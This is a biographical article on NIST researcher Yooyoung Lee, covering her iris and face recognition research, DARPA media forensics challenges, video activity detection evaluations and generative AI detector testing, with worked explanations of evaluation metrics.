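# Yooyoung Lee: NIST computer scientist in biometrics, media forensics and generative AI evaluation

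## Lee's career and how NIST tests systems

Yooyoung Lee is a supervisory computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. She leads its AI Technologies Group and NIST GenAI, a program that tests generative AI systems and tools for detecting their output. Before working on generative AI, she researched iris and face recognition, detecting altered images and videos, spotting human activities in long recordings, and identifying the language a person is speaking. She did nearly all of this research in teams.

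NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, describes its job as working with industry, universities and other federal agencies to advance measurement science, develop standard protocols and test methods, and generate data. Software is harder to measure than length or time because the accuracy of a face matcher or a text detector has no unit and changes with the test data. The Information Technology Laboratory, one of NIST's six laboratories, addresses this problem largely through what NIST calls evaluations, organized tests in which outside teams run their systems on common data and NIST scores the results by published rules.

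### Education, first papers and sponsors

Lee holds a doctorate in computer science and engineering from Chung-Ang University in South Korea. Her dissertation dealt with a video-based system for iris recognition, according to her NIST staff page, *Yooyoung Lee (Fed)* (2019, last updated 5 August 2026). It included an analysis of sensitivity and robustness, meaning how much the system's performance shifts when its settings or the images change. The dissertation dates from 2012, and by then she had been publishing with NIST researchers for about three years. *An Automated Video-Based System For Iris Recognition* (Lee, Phillips and Micheals, 2009) introduced the system, and *Improvements in Video-Based Automated System for Iris Recognition (VASIR)* (Lee, Micheals and Phillips, 2009) followed that December.

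No available source gives the date she joined NIST, and the 2009 papers show only collaboration. The earliest firm evidence that she worked there is the title page of a March 2011 NIST report, which lists her address as the agency's Information Access Division (Lee, Micheals and colleagues, 2011). That was before the date of her dissertation. It is unclear whether she was on staff, since NIST, by its own older count, hosts more than 2,800 visiting researchers a year.

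The varied papers listed under Lee's name are probably the work of one researcher, although bibliographic databases sometimes merge people who share a name. The *Yooyoung Lee* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, and NIST's *Search Publications by* page for Lee share papers on face quality, media forensics and language recognition, and the co-authors match. Recurring co-authors include P. Jonathon Phillips and the statistician James Filliben in biometrics, Jonathan Fiscus and Haiying Guan in media forensics, and the statistician Hariharan Iyer in work on generative AI.

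Other parts of the government sponsor much of this research. NIST names four sponsors of programs to which Lee has contributed:

- IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies
- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which does the same for the military
- the FBI, or Federal Bureau of Investigation
- the Department of Defense (DoD) itself

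The clearest link is to DARPA. The older part of the NIST publication list includes slides that Lee and her colleagues prepared for meetings of DARPA's Media Forensics program in 2017 and 2020. Around 2021, reviewers from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote that the Multimodal Information Group, then part of Lee's division, had an excellent reputation for statistical rigor in designing evaluations, which had led to large demand from outside agencies.

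Lee has also completed a course called Essentials of Forensic Interpretation at the University of Lausanne in Switzerland. NIST gives no date for the course but says it covers probabilistic reasoning and the evaluation of evidence. This relates fairly directly to her other work, because a forensic examiner who gets a score from a face matcher or a deepfake detector still has to explain how strongly that score supports one account of events over another.

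### Her division and her group

For most of her time at NIST, Lee worked in the Information Access Division. The National Academies' *Overview of the Information Technology Laboratory* (2025) describes the division's field as applying AI in human language technologies, biometrics, search, information retrieval and natural language processing. She was still there in March 2025, when *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (Lee and Iyer, 2025) presented the results of the GenAI program's first text test. The August 2026 staff page lists her in the Technology Test and Evaluation Division.

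Lee seems to have stayed in the same division, which changed its name. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for a meeting on 27 March 2026 list Mark Przybocki as chief of the Information Access Division, and NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation Division Staff* now lists him as chief under the new name. The fields of work are also the same. The name seems to have changed between that meeting and 5 August 2026, when *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported on a program that the renamed division had announced.

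NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation Division* page gives no reason for the change. It was probably part of a wider reorganization, since the laboratory now also has a division for AI research and standards. NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* page describes that division, which is missing from the agency's older list of offices, *Organizational Unit*.

The date Lee became group leader is also uncertain. The older list has four groups in her division (Image, Multimodal Information, Retrieval, and Visualization and Usability) and no AI Technologies Group, so the group must be fairly new, at least under that name. The team list that Lee and Iyer showed in March 2025 gives her title as "Computer Scientist", and by August 2026 she was group leader. This suggests she was appointed between those dates, but she could already have been leader in March 2025, because the list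 gives everyone's profession ("Statistician", "Social Scientist") and nobody's rank. Her role in NIST GenAI may well be older than the group post, because NIST named her as the program's principal investigator on undated slides that introduced it as new.

The two jobs overlap heavily. NIST's *AI Technologies Group Staff* page lists ten people besides an acting office manager, and seven of them, including Lee, were on the NIST GenAI team in March 2025.

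On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the group's page became NIST's *Super Intelligence Technologies Group (SITG)*. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that agencies have followed the order unevenly. NIST's list of the group's staff, for example, still has the old name. Lee's name does not appear on the new page, but the group's description and its place in the division leave little doubt that it is her group.

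### An evaluation from plan to workshop

NIST's testing procedure grew out of speech recognition. Its Speech Group dates from the 1980s, according to NIST's *Multimedia Language Technologies Group* page, and an early National Academies review refers to the speech tests by their nickname, "bake-offs". The group later applied the same procedure to text, video and combinations of media, according to NIST's *Mark A. Przybocki (Fed)* page. The first text test of NIST GenAI, which tested whether detectors could distinguish AI-written summaries from human ones, followed the usual order of steps.

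The evaluation began with a plan for detector teams, which NIST dates to 1 April 2024, almost a year before the results. A plan of this kind defines the tasks, the conditions under which systems attempt them, the file formats for input and output, and the measures that NIST will use for scoring. Publishing the measures in advance prevents both the teams and NIST from choosing a favorable one after seeing the results.

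Every team then received the same test items, for which NIST knew the right answers. Lee and Iyer report that the first test set had 104 summaries, 40 by people and 64 by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The right answers were easy to record because NIST had produced the AI summaries itself. They can be much harder to get, as in media forensics, where Lee and her co-authors had to build a tool that logged how each image or video had been manipulated. Without that history, nobody could grade a detector properly.

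Each detector had to give every summary a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts it rated as more likely to be AI-written. Eleven teams made 348 valid detector submissions over the whole test. The teams ran their own systems and sent back only the output, so they had access to the test items. Lee helped run a stricter evaluation in 2020, on activity detection in video, in which NIST ran the teams' software on sequestered data, which the teams never saw.

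Scoring is mostly mechanical, since NIST compares the scores with the right answers and computes the measures named in the plan. NIST has to use some judgment when submissions are not serious attempts. One detector submission gave every summary a score of 1, and Lee and Iyer concluded that NIST would have to remove such entries before drawing inferences from the data.

The last step was a workshop on 26 March 2025, where Lee and Iyer presented the results and a list of the test's weaknesses. A full report followed in June, and the plan for a new text challenge that built on this round came out in September.

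A developer could compute the same measures itself, but it could not easily show that its system was not trained on the test items. Modern models train on enormous collections of text and images, and a public benchmark can end up in them unintentionally. The model then does well partly from memory. NIST addresses this problem with the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a program that Lee's division announced in summer 2026. Outside organizations contribute datasets that nobody else can access, and developers submit models for testing on them.

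An outside test also makes it possible to rank systems, because they are all tested on the same items under the same rules. If two companies each report 95% accuracy on their own data, those figures don't show which system is better. NIST is also neutral, since it has no competing product. The early National Academies review described that neutrality, combined with expertise, as the laboratory's particular value to industry.

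Lee and Iyer warned their audience that a test result carries over to real use only as far as the test set resembles the real application. They also warned that their figures were descriptive statistics, without estimates of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary, so a ranking covers only the systems whose makers chose to enter.

### Targets, thresholds and error rates

The tests in Lee's career share a small set of measures, though the terms vary by field. A target is an item the system should flag, such as a pair of images of the same eye in iris recognition or an AI-written text in NIST GenAI. Any other item is a non-target. The system gives each item a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes".

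Suppose that three targets score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two non-targets score 0.7 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5 the system finds all three targets, but it also wrongly flags one of the two non-targets, the one at 0.7. Raising the cut-off gets rid of that mistake at the price of another:

| Cut-off | Targets accepted | Targets missed | Non-targets wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
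| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In biometrics the last column is called the false accept rate (FAR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The verification rate (VR) is the share of true matches that it accepts. VR means little without FAR, because a system that accepts everybody has a perfect VR. Researchers therefore state the two together. In the example, VR is 100% at a FAR of 50%, and 67% at a FAR of zero.

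The equal error rate (EER) summarizes the trade-off in one number, the error rate at the threshold where the false accept rate equals the false reject rate (the share of targets missed). A lower EER is better. With only five scores, no threshold makes the two rates equal. Between the second and third rows of the table, false accepts fall from 50% to zero while misses stay at 33%, so a straight line between the two points gives an EER of 33%.

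AUC, the area under the curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, which plots the share of targets accepted against the share of non-targets accepted at every possible cut-off. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, so you can also calculate it by counting pairs. Three targets and two non-targets make six pairs. The system ranks five of them correctly, but it scores one target at 0.6, below a non-target at 0.7. The AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Ties count as half, so the submission that gave every summary a 1 has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

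A single item also affects the AUC less when the test set is larger. In the example, each non-target is in three of the six pairs, so one unusual non-target could move the AUC by as much as 0.5. The 104-summary test set has 2,560 pairs, and one unusual human text can move the AUC by at most 0.025.

AUC does not measure whether each score is accurate on its own. If all five scores in the example were halved, their order would stay the same and the AUC would still be 0.83, but no target would reach 0.5, and a user with that cut-off would find none of them. For this reason, NIST GenAI reports AUC together with the Brier score, which measures how far each score is from the right answer.

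## Iris and face recognition, 2009 to 2014

Iris recognition identifies people by the texture of the colored ring around the pupil. By 2009 commercial systems did this very accurately from still photographs, as long as people stood in the right place and held their heads straight. In a UK Passport Service trial, participants preferred iris recognition to fingerprints and face recognition but had trouble getting into position, especially if they were disabled.

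Lee and her NIST co-authors developed VASIR (Video-based Automated System for Iris Recognition), an open-source system for recognizing people as they walk past a camera. Commercial vendors hid their algorithms, so researchers needed a system they could inspect, take apart and compare with their own work. NIST already had one, IrisBEE, which dated from 2005 and built on earlier code by Libor Masek, but it handled only still images.

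### How VASIR works

The videos came from a portal called Iris on the Move, which lights people with near-infrared lamps as they walk and films them from about 3 meters away at 15 frames a second. The iris is about 100 pixels wide in these frames, but usually more than 200 in a good picture from the LG 2200, a still camera that gives spoken instructions on where to stand. *VASIR* (Lee, Micheals and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of the system.

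VASIR first searches every frame for a pair of eyes, using a detector from the free software library OpenCV. The detector compares the brightness of neighboring rectangles in 19 stages and rejects a patch of the image as soon as it fails one, which limits the computation spent on areas such as hair and shoulders. VASIR then rotates the image until the pupils are level and cuts out each eye.

Next, VASIR scores each eye image for sharpness. A Sobel filter measures how abruptly brightness changes at each pixel, horizontally (Gh) and vertically (Gv), and the quality score is the average of √(Gh² + Gv²) over the whole image. Blurred images score low because their edges are soft. VASIR keeps the highest-scoring frame for each eye. Two people also picked the best frames manually, and VASIR recognized walkers almost equally well from their choices and its own. Lee and colleagues had already reported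 the same result in 2009.

The software then isolates the iris. It finds the pupil as the largest dark disc, searches for the outer edge of the iris around the same center, and draws a curve along each eyelid through three points. IrisBEE drew eyelids as straight horizontal lines, which fit badly. In a test on 252 eye images from videos of people walking, VASIR outlined the pupil, iris and eyelids correctly in 75.4% of the images, compared with 44.1% for IrisBEE.

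Pupils widen and shrink, so two pictures of one iris rarely have the same shape. VASIR deals with this by unrolling the ring into a rectangle. Each point gets an angle θ and a number r, which runs from 0 at the pupil's edge to 1 at the outer edge of the iris:

x(r, θ) = (1 − r) · x_pupil(θ) + r · x_outer(θ)

The formula for y is the same. A point halfway across the ring has r = 0.5 and lands in the middle row of the rectangle, however wide the pupil is.

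A filter that responds to fine texture then runs along the rows and produces a complex number at each point. VASIR keeps only the signs of each number's real and imaginary parts, as two bits, so a rectangle of 240 by 20 points becomes a code of 9,600 bits.

Some of those bits describe eyelashes or reflections, so a mask marks them as unusable. VASIR also masks points where the filter's response is extremely weak or extremely strong, on the assumption that these are noise. An earlier method masked "fragile" bits, which flip easily because one part of the complex number is close to zero. On video of people walking, Lee and colleagues found that their mask raised VR by 7% compared with the fragile-bit method.

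Finally, VASIR compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the share of usable bits that differ. If two ten-bit codes have eight usable bits and differ in two of them, the distance is 0.25. Codes from different eyes differ in roughly half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would, so a distance well below 0.5 indicates a match.

A tilted head moves the pattern sideways in the rectangle, so VASIR repeats the comparison with one code shifted left and right and keeps the smallest distance. In a rectangle 240 points wide, one step corresponds to 1.5 degrees of tilt. Lee and colleagues added shifts up and down, which help when the software slightly misplaces the edge of the pupil or iris.

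### How accurate it was

The 2013 paper reports tests of VASIR on videos of people walking and on the still images from the Iris Challenge Evaluation 2005, a NIST test for which other developers had already submitted results. The table also lists IrisBEE and Iritech, one of the best commercial systems in that test.

| System and images | FAR | VR, left eye | VR, right eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| VASIR, best frame of each walking video | 0.01 | 65.8% | 65.7% |
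| VASIR, all frames with eyes | 0.01 | 31.0% | 34.6% |
| VASIR, still images | 0.001 | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| IrisBEE, still images | 0.001 | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Iritech, still images | 0.001 | 99.2% | 99.5% |

Choosing the best frame roughly doubled the verification rate on walking video. Nearly a third of the extracted frames were blurred, and another 8% were so dark that an eye was barely visible. Even with the best frames, VASIR still rejected about a third of true matches. A real portal would have done slightly worse, because these rates leave out 42 of the 628 videos. In 30 of them both eyes were never visible, and in the other 12 VASIR failed to find them.

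Poor images mainly cause missed matches. In *Ocular and Iris Recognition Baseline Algorithm* (2011), Lee, Micheals and colleagues found a correlation of −0.52 between image quality and Hamming distance when both images showed the same person's eye, but only −0.11 when they showed different people's eyes. The weaker correlation makes sense because iris codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits whether or not the images are sharp.

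They also tried comparing the whole area around the eye, including the lashes and sometimes the eyebrow. On distant images at a FAR of 0.001, this gave a VR of 20.3% for the left eye, compared with 11.8% for the iris alone. Combining the two gave 28.9%. In some pairs, both images came from the same walk and had nearly the same lighting and pose, which probably helped the whole-eye method more than the iris method.

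On still images, VASIR was clearly better than IrisBEE. It had also improved since 2011, when *Robust Iris Recognition Baseline for the Grand Challenge* (Lee, Micheals and colleagues) reported rates of 88.5% and 90.3%. It still performed far worse than the best closed systems. On the left eye, it rejected almost ten times as many true matches as Iritech, whose result was eight years older. On the right eye, ten of the thirteen other systems outperformed it. These results support using VASIR as an open baseline, particularly for video, but not as a first choice for accuracy.

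These figures are more than a decade old. NIST has also evaluated iris recognition in a separate series called Iris Exchange (IREX).

### Which settings matter

In *Sensitivity Analysis for Biometric Systems* (2012), Lee, Filliben and colleagues tried to find which of VASIR's dozens of adjustable settings mattered most. Researchers often change one setting at a time and leave the others at their starting values. This can be badly misleading when settings interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a system is 60% accurate with options A and B both off, 62% with only A on, 61% with only B on, and 80% with both on. Someone who tries one option at a time will conclude that neither does much, because they never test both together.

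Testing every combination solves the problem, but the number of runs grows very quickly. Five on/off settings need 32 runs and ten need 1,024. An orthogonal fractional design uses only some of the combinations, selected so that each option occurs equally often, and so does each pairing of options from any two settings. Here is such a design for three settings, with four runs instead of eight:

| Run | A | B | C |
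|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on |
| 2 | on | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | on |

To estimate the effect of A, you subtract the average of runs 1 and 3 from the average of runs 2 and 4. B and C are each on once and off once in both pairs, so their own effects cancel out. The drawback of using only four runs is that they can't separate the effect of C from an interaction between A and B, because C is on exactly when A and B are the same. Larger designs have less of this problem.

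Lee and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simulated chemical process with five settings and known effects. The response was the percentage of material that reacted. The catalyst had the largest true effect, 19.5, followed by its interaction with temperature, at 13.25.

| Design | Runs | Estimated effect of the catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 32 | 19.5 |
| Orthogonal, half of the combinations | 16 | 20.5 |
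| Orthogonal, a quarter of the combinations | 8 | 20.25 |
| One setting at a time | 6 | 2.0 |

Changing one setting at a time made the catalyst look like the least important of the five settings. The orthogonal design came close to the truth with eight runs, so the small number of runs was not the main reason. An analyst using those eight runs would still have to check that the effect came from the catalyst, because the design mixed the catalyst's effect with an interaction between two other settings.

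The team listed 71 factors that might affect VASIR's performance, 38 of them in the software and the rest in the people, cameras and surroundings. Studying all of these and their pairwise interactions would have taken about 2,500 runs. The team had two weeks of computing time, enough for about 500 runs, so it chose eight software settings to study. Testing every combination of these would have taken 768 runs, and an orthogonal design halved that to 384. Each run used left-eye images from 204 videos of 102 people walking, two per person from different sessions.

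| Setting | Options tried | Best option | Effect on VR at FAR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality metric | 3 | Sobel filter | 0.041 |
| Similarity metric | 4 | Weighted Euclidean distance | 0.038 |
| Eyelid outline | 2 | Curves | 0.026 |
| Leveling the eyes | 2 | On | 0.020 |
| Sideways shifts | 2 | 5 rather than 10 | 0.017 |
| Rows in the rectangle | 2 | 32 rather than 20 | 0.011 |
| Masking of strong responses | 2 | No clear difference | 0.006 |
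| Filter wavelength | 2 | No clear difference | 0.003 |

An effect of 0.041 means that average VR was 4.1 percentage points higher with the best quality metric than with the worst. The first six effects were statistically significant. The best combination of settings had a VR about 12.8% higher and an EER about 9.2% lower than the worst. The best similarity metric depended on the performance measure. Hamming distance did best on EER and on VR at a FAR of 0.10.

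The ranking somewhat favors the top two settings, the quality and similarity metrics, because they were the only ones with more than two options. Lee and colleagues defined a setting's effect as the largest gap between any two of its options, so extra options give a setting more chances to show a large effect.

Only three of the 28 pairs of settings interacted noticeably in their effect on VR at a FAR of 0.01. Changing one setting at a time would therefore probably have misled the team less than in the chemical example, but the team could learn this only from a design that measures interactions.

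The study covered only the left eye and the matching of one walking video with another. The team kept the other 30 software settings fixed and warned that different values might change the conclusions. It also took its 204 videos from the collection it later used for the 2013 accuracy test, so the 65.8% in that test may be slightly optimistic. In the 2013 journal version of *Sensitivity Analysis for Biometric Systems*, Lee, Filliben and colleagues argued that the method would work equally well for fingerprints, faces, voices and DNA.

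### Other cameras, and faces in video

The next study looked at the camera, which the sensitivity analysis had left out. In *A Baseline for Assessing Biometrics Performance Robustness*, Lee, Filliben and colleagues (2013) ran an open-source iris algorithm on seven datasets from six sensors: three stationary, one handheld and two that work at a distance. They ranked the datasets by four performance measures and compared the result with a ranking from a survey of biometrics experts. The two agreed closely, which suggests the test procedure captures what experts mean by difficult data, although another algorithm might have ranked the datasets differently.

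In 2014 Lee applied the same kind of analysis to faces. The size and angle of a face change from frame to frame in a video, so it isn't obvious how to give the whole video a single face size. Lee, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Face Quality and Factor Measures for Video*, compared several ways to do this, using videos of 265 people who were bouncing a ball, reading a paper or blowing bubbles and mostly not looking at the camera. They ran three face recognition algorithms on these videos. The best, a commercial system called PittPatt, reached a VR of 48% with a fixed camera and 38% with handheld ones, at a FAR of 0.01.

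A property averaged over all frames generally predicted the matching scores better than the same property measured only in the pair of frames that an algorithm had relied on. The best predictor was face detection confidence, the software's rating of how certain a detection is. For each pair of videos, the team used the lower of the two averages. Its correlation with the matching scores of pairs showing the same person was between 0.49 and 0.62, depending on the algorithm. Face size was the second-best predictor. A system could use such measures to reject a poor video before trying to match it.

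The scene and the camera had the largest effects on accuracy. *Generalizing Face Quality and Factor Measures to Video* (2014), the conference version, also reports this. All three algorithms were less accurate on outdoor scenes. Each handheld camera filmed only one or two scenes, so the handheld videos can't show how much of this was due to the scene rather than the camera. The fixed camera filmed all six scenes, and accuracy was also lower on its outdoor videos.

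The algorithms also recognized men more accurately than women, and Asian people more accurately than white people. The comparison by race is weak evidence about people in general because it compares 33 Asian participants with 214 white participants. Lee and colleagues pointed to the very large number of video pairs, but many pairs of the same few people provide little information about anyone else.

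Lee was also one of 13 co-authors of *The IJCB 2014 PaSC Video Face and Person Recognition Competition* (Beveridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), which describes entries from four institutions to a competition that used the handheld videos. The best entry at matching video to video came from the Stevens Institute of Technology in the US. It had a VR of 26% at a FAR of 0.01, compared with 8% for an open-source baseline. PittPatt had reached 38% on nearly the same videos. The best entry in a later evaluation had twice the VR of the Stevens entry.

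The competition results were also a reason for caution about using detection confidence as a measure of quality. Beveridge and colleagues analyzed the two best entries and found that higher confidence went with only modestly better results for the Stevens algorithm and made no visible difference for the one from the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia.

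## Media forensics, video and language recognition, 2017 to 2023

Media forensics is the work of finding out whether an image, video or recording was altered, how, and from what sources. Lee moved into this field in the mid-2010s. She published on faces in video in September 2014, and the next entry in NIST's list of her publications is a set of April 2017 slides about testing software that detects altered media. No available source explains why she changed fields. Much of her earlier method still applied, because forensic detectors, like biometric systems, produce scores.

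### DARPA's program and NIST's part in it

The slides are from Media Forensics (MediFor), a DARPA program to develop software that automatically assesses the integrity of images and videos. In *2018 MediFor Challenge*, Fiscus, Guan and colleagues describe NIST as the program's evaluator, which defined the tasks. Six other organizations, including the contractor PAR Government and the University of Michigan, produced the data, according to NIST slides (2020).

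NIST ran the tests yearly from 2017 to 2020. The first was the Nimble Challenge, after which NIST renamed the series the Media Forensics Challenge (MFC). Jonathan Fiscus presented the first results for the team (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, *The 2017 Nimble Challenge Evaluation*, 2017). Haiying Guan was a co-principal investigator of the MFC project (NIST, *Haiying Guan (Fed)*, 2019). Lee was also on the team and was first author of its summary of the 2018 challenge.

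### The tasks

The basic task was manipulation detection, judging whether someone had altered an image or video. A system could also try to locate the alteration. For an image, it returned a mask, a second image marking the changed pixels. For a video, it marked the changed stretches of time. In a related task, the system received two images and had to decide whether someone had pasted part of one into the other.

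Camera verification checks whether a photo or video came from a particular camera. A sensor's pixels differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, which leaves a faint pattern that can identify the camera. Event verification checks whether a photo comes from a claimed event. In 2018 NIST also tested detectors on media from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early type of image generator in which two neural networks train against each other.

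Provenance analysis tries to reconstruct where an image came from. NIST split it into two tasks. In provenance filtering, the system searches a very large collection for images related to a given image, such as the original photo or the source of a pasted object. In graph building, the system also has to work out which image came from which.

### Why the data needed an editing history

PAR Government and NIST developed a journaling tool that recorded each edit to an image as someone made it. The tool saved the image after every step, along with the type of edit and a mask of the changed area. NIST needed these records because it could not collect altered images from the internet and label them afterwards, since good edits can fool even forensic analysts.

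Suppose an editor erases a car from a street photo, pastes in a person from a second photo and then adjusts the colors. The journal holds four versions of the street photo and the second photo, with links showing which image led to which. These records supply the correct answers for several tasks. The final image counts as altered, the mask covers the areas where the car was and the person is, and the graph of five images is the answer for provenance. The color adjustment affects the whole image, so it needs no mask. NIST could also score a detector on a single type of edit, such as pasted objects.

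Manual editing is slow and expensive, so NIST added two kinds of automatically produced images. Software made some by extending journals that people had created, and made the others from start to finish. In the 2018 image test, 30% of the journals were made by people, 31% were extended by software and 39% were fully automatic.

### The 2018 challenge

*2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, by Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020), reports results for 25 teams from universities and companies. No team entered every task. The table gives the system with the highest AUC in each task. The last column gives the share of targets the system found at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of non-targets.

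| Task | Teams | Targets | Non-targets | Best AUC | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 17 | 3,265 | 14,156 | 0.83 | 47% |
| Altered videos | 4 | 323 | 713 | 0.59 | 12% |
| Pasted regions | 4 | 1,105 | 15,618 | 0.77 | 62% |
| Event verification | 2 | 600 | 6,600 | 0.85 | 48% |
| Camera verification, images | 8 | 2,440 | 2,835 | 0.87 | 77% |
| Camera verification, videos | 3 | 101 | 188 | 0.70 | 35% |
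| GAN images | 9 | 855 | 485 | 0.79 | 59% |
| GAN videos | 5 | 50 | 68 | 0.74 | 58% |

(The paper's text gives slightly higher counts for pasted regions, 1,327 targets and 16,673 non-targets.)

The best image detector missed more than half of the altered images at that threshold, and the best video detector was only a little better than guessing. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues used each team's best submission on the test itself, and the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck. One team had 27 submissions for the image task.

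Locating the alteration was harder still. NIST scored the masks with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect mask and 0 for one unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of altered pixels that the system marked and FN the number it missed. FP is the number of unaltered pixels it marked, and TN the number it left unmarked. If an image has 100 pixels, ten of them altered, and a system marks ten pixels, the MCC is 0.22 when three of the marked pixels are altered and 0.33 when four are. The best score in the 2018 image test was 0.26. Counting correct pixels would be a poor measure, because a system that marked nothing in the 100-pixel example would be 90% right.

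NIST also scored each mask at the threshold that gave the highest MCC, and a user couldn't choose that threshold without already knowing which pixels were changed. The team with the best image detector reached an MCC of only 0.15. A good detector may therefore be of little help to an analyst who needs to know what was changed.

The paper gives separate results for three types of edit, each from the six or seven teams whose systems were suited to it, but doesn't rank types of edit by how often systems missed them. The best AUC was 0.81 for cloning (copying part of an image elsewhere in it), 0.81 for removing content and 0.83 for cropping, so none of the three stood out as much easier or harder. Some systems did better on edits made by people and others on automatic edits.

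The team warned that the GAN results should be read more cautiously than the rest. Altered images in that test often combined GAN edits with ordinary ones such as color changes, so a detector could get the right answer without detecting the GAN edits.

### Tracing where an image came from

In the 2018 provenance tasks, systems were good at finding related images but poor at connecting them. The best of three systems found 90% of the related images among its top 300 candidates, from a collection of about a million. For graph building, NIST measured the overlap between the system's graph and the true one:

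overlap = 2 × (shared images + shared links) / (all images and links in both graphs)

Suppose the true graph and the system's graph each have four images and three links, but only three of the system's images and one of its links are right. The overlap is 2 × (3 + 1) / 14, or 0.57. The best score in 2018 was also 0.57, from a system with an overlap of 0.79 for images alone and 0.29 for links alone.

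In *Media Forensics Challenge Image Provenance Evaluation and State-of-the-Art Analysis* (2020), Xiongnan Jin, Lee and colleagues followed the same three research teams over four years. By 2020 the collection had grown to 2 million images, with 1,571 editing histories of up to 75 images each. Lee was the second author, and a journal version, *MFC-Prov*, appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2022.

The main result was the same gap as in 2018: across 20 types of edit in the 2020 images, the systems found between 81% and 96% of the related images, but the overlap of their graphs was only 0.36 to 0.65. Scores had not risen steadily over the years, but Jin and colleagues thought comparing years might be meaningless because both the data and the systems had changed.

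All three systems had more trouble finding related images when the picture in question contained GAN edits. Pasted objects and changes to layer opacity were hard in both tasks, while distortions were easy. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because the team looked at one factor at a time in unbalanced data. Images with GAN edits may also have differed in other ways, such as the number of edits. Lee's 2012 study of iris recognition had used a balanced design to avoid this problem.

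*Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) reports that its method is 16.7% to 56.1% more accurate than existing methods and responds in an average of 3 seconds on a collection of about 10 million images, compared with 12 minutes for the previous best approach.

### OpenMFC and newer AI images

In 2020 NIST opened its forensic tests to participants worldwide as the Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC). Guan was its technical lead, and Lee was the second author, after Guan, of its 2021 report and 2022 evaluation plan. By July 2021 more than 300 people in 26 countries and regions had used the MFC datasets, according to NIST, but few teams entered the public challenge. The leaderboards on NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* page have no entries for altered videos or for a beginners' task on pasted regions that NIST added in 2022.

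The last scheduled workshop was in November 2023, the last scores date from June 2024, and NIST now lists the evaluation as finished. NIST returned to the subject in 2026 with a deepfake challenge, part of NIST GenAI.

OpenMFC doesn't measure how well detectors work on images from current AI generators, because its deepfake images and videos came from the 2018 challenge. The best public entry for images had an AUC of 0.69, down from 0.79 in 2018, and the best for videos reached 0.82, up from 0.74. Detectors can also lose accuracy on ordinary edits when the images are unfamiliar. One detector had an AUC above 0.99 on its developers' own training and validation images, but about 0.81 on unseen images from the 2020 challenge. A larger drop seems likely with current generators, many of which don't use GANs, so the MFC scores are best read as a record of past performance.

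### Activities in long videos

While the forensic tests were running, Lee was first author of two papers on Activities in Extended Video (ActEV), an evaluation NIST developed for an IARPA program on video analysis. Systems had to search long security-camera recordings for activities such as opening a car trunk or making a U-turn, and identify when each one started and ended. Afzal Godil and Fiscus were the principal investigators, according to *ActEV18* (Godil, Fiscus and colleagues, 2018).

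ActEV grew out of a surveillance task in TRECVID, NIST's series of tests of video analysis and search. dblp lists Lee as a co-author of the TRECVID overviews for 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. George Awad is the first author of these large joint papers. *TRECVID 2020* (Awad, Butt and colleagues, 2021), for example, has 17 authors.

The main measure was the share of activities that a system missed when it raised 0.15 false alarms per minute of video, or about one every seven minutes. *ActEV18* (Lee, Fiscus and colleagues, 2019) reports that fifteen teams took part in 2018. The best system in the first round, from the UMD team, missed 62% on average across 12 activities. Turning vehicles were the easiest to detect.

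In 2019 IARPA offered prize money, and NIST ran the competition in two phases. Eighteen teams entered the first, processing the test videos on their own computers. They could submit results repeatedly and see their scores immediately, so they could tune their systems to the test. NIST then invited the six best teams that were eligible for a prize to send in their software. Three did, and NIST ran their software on videos it had withheld from the teams.

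Lee, Fiscus and colleagues (2020), in *Summary of the 2019 Activity Detection in Extended Videos Prize Challenge*, give these average miss rates for the three:

| Team | First phase | Sequestered videos |
|---|---|---|
| BUPT-MCPRL | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| vireoJD-MM | 76.8% | 90.6% |
| NtechLab | 80.6% | 92.5% |

These are weighted rates. For each activity, NIST added 8 to the number of missed instances and 10 to the total number, which pulls the result toward 80% when there are few instances. A system that misses 5 of 10 instances gets 13/20, or 65%, while one that misses 500 of 1,000 gets 50.3%. The adjustment limits how much a rare activity can swing the average.

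All three systems did much worse on the sequestered videos. Some of the drop may be due to tuning in the first phase. However, the second phase also used a different dataset, with other cameras and places, so the results can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of harder or less familiar videos.

The prizes depended on more than accuracy. Although vireoJD-MM was more accurate than NtechLab, it came third, behind NtechLab, because its software failed on some videos and broke the speed rule by taking more than 20 times the videos' length to run.

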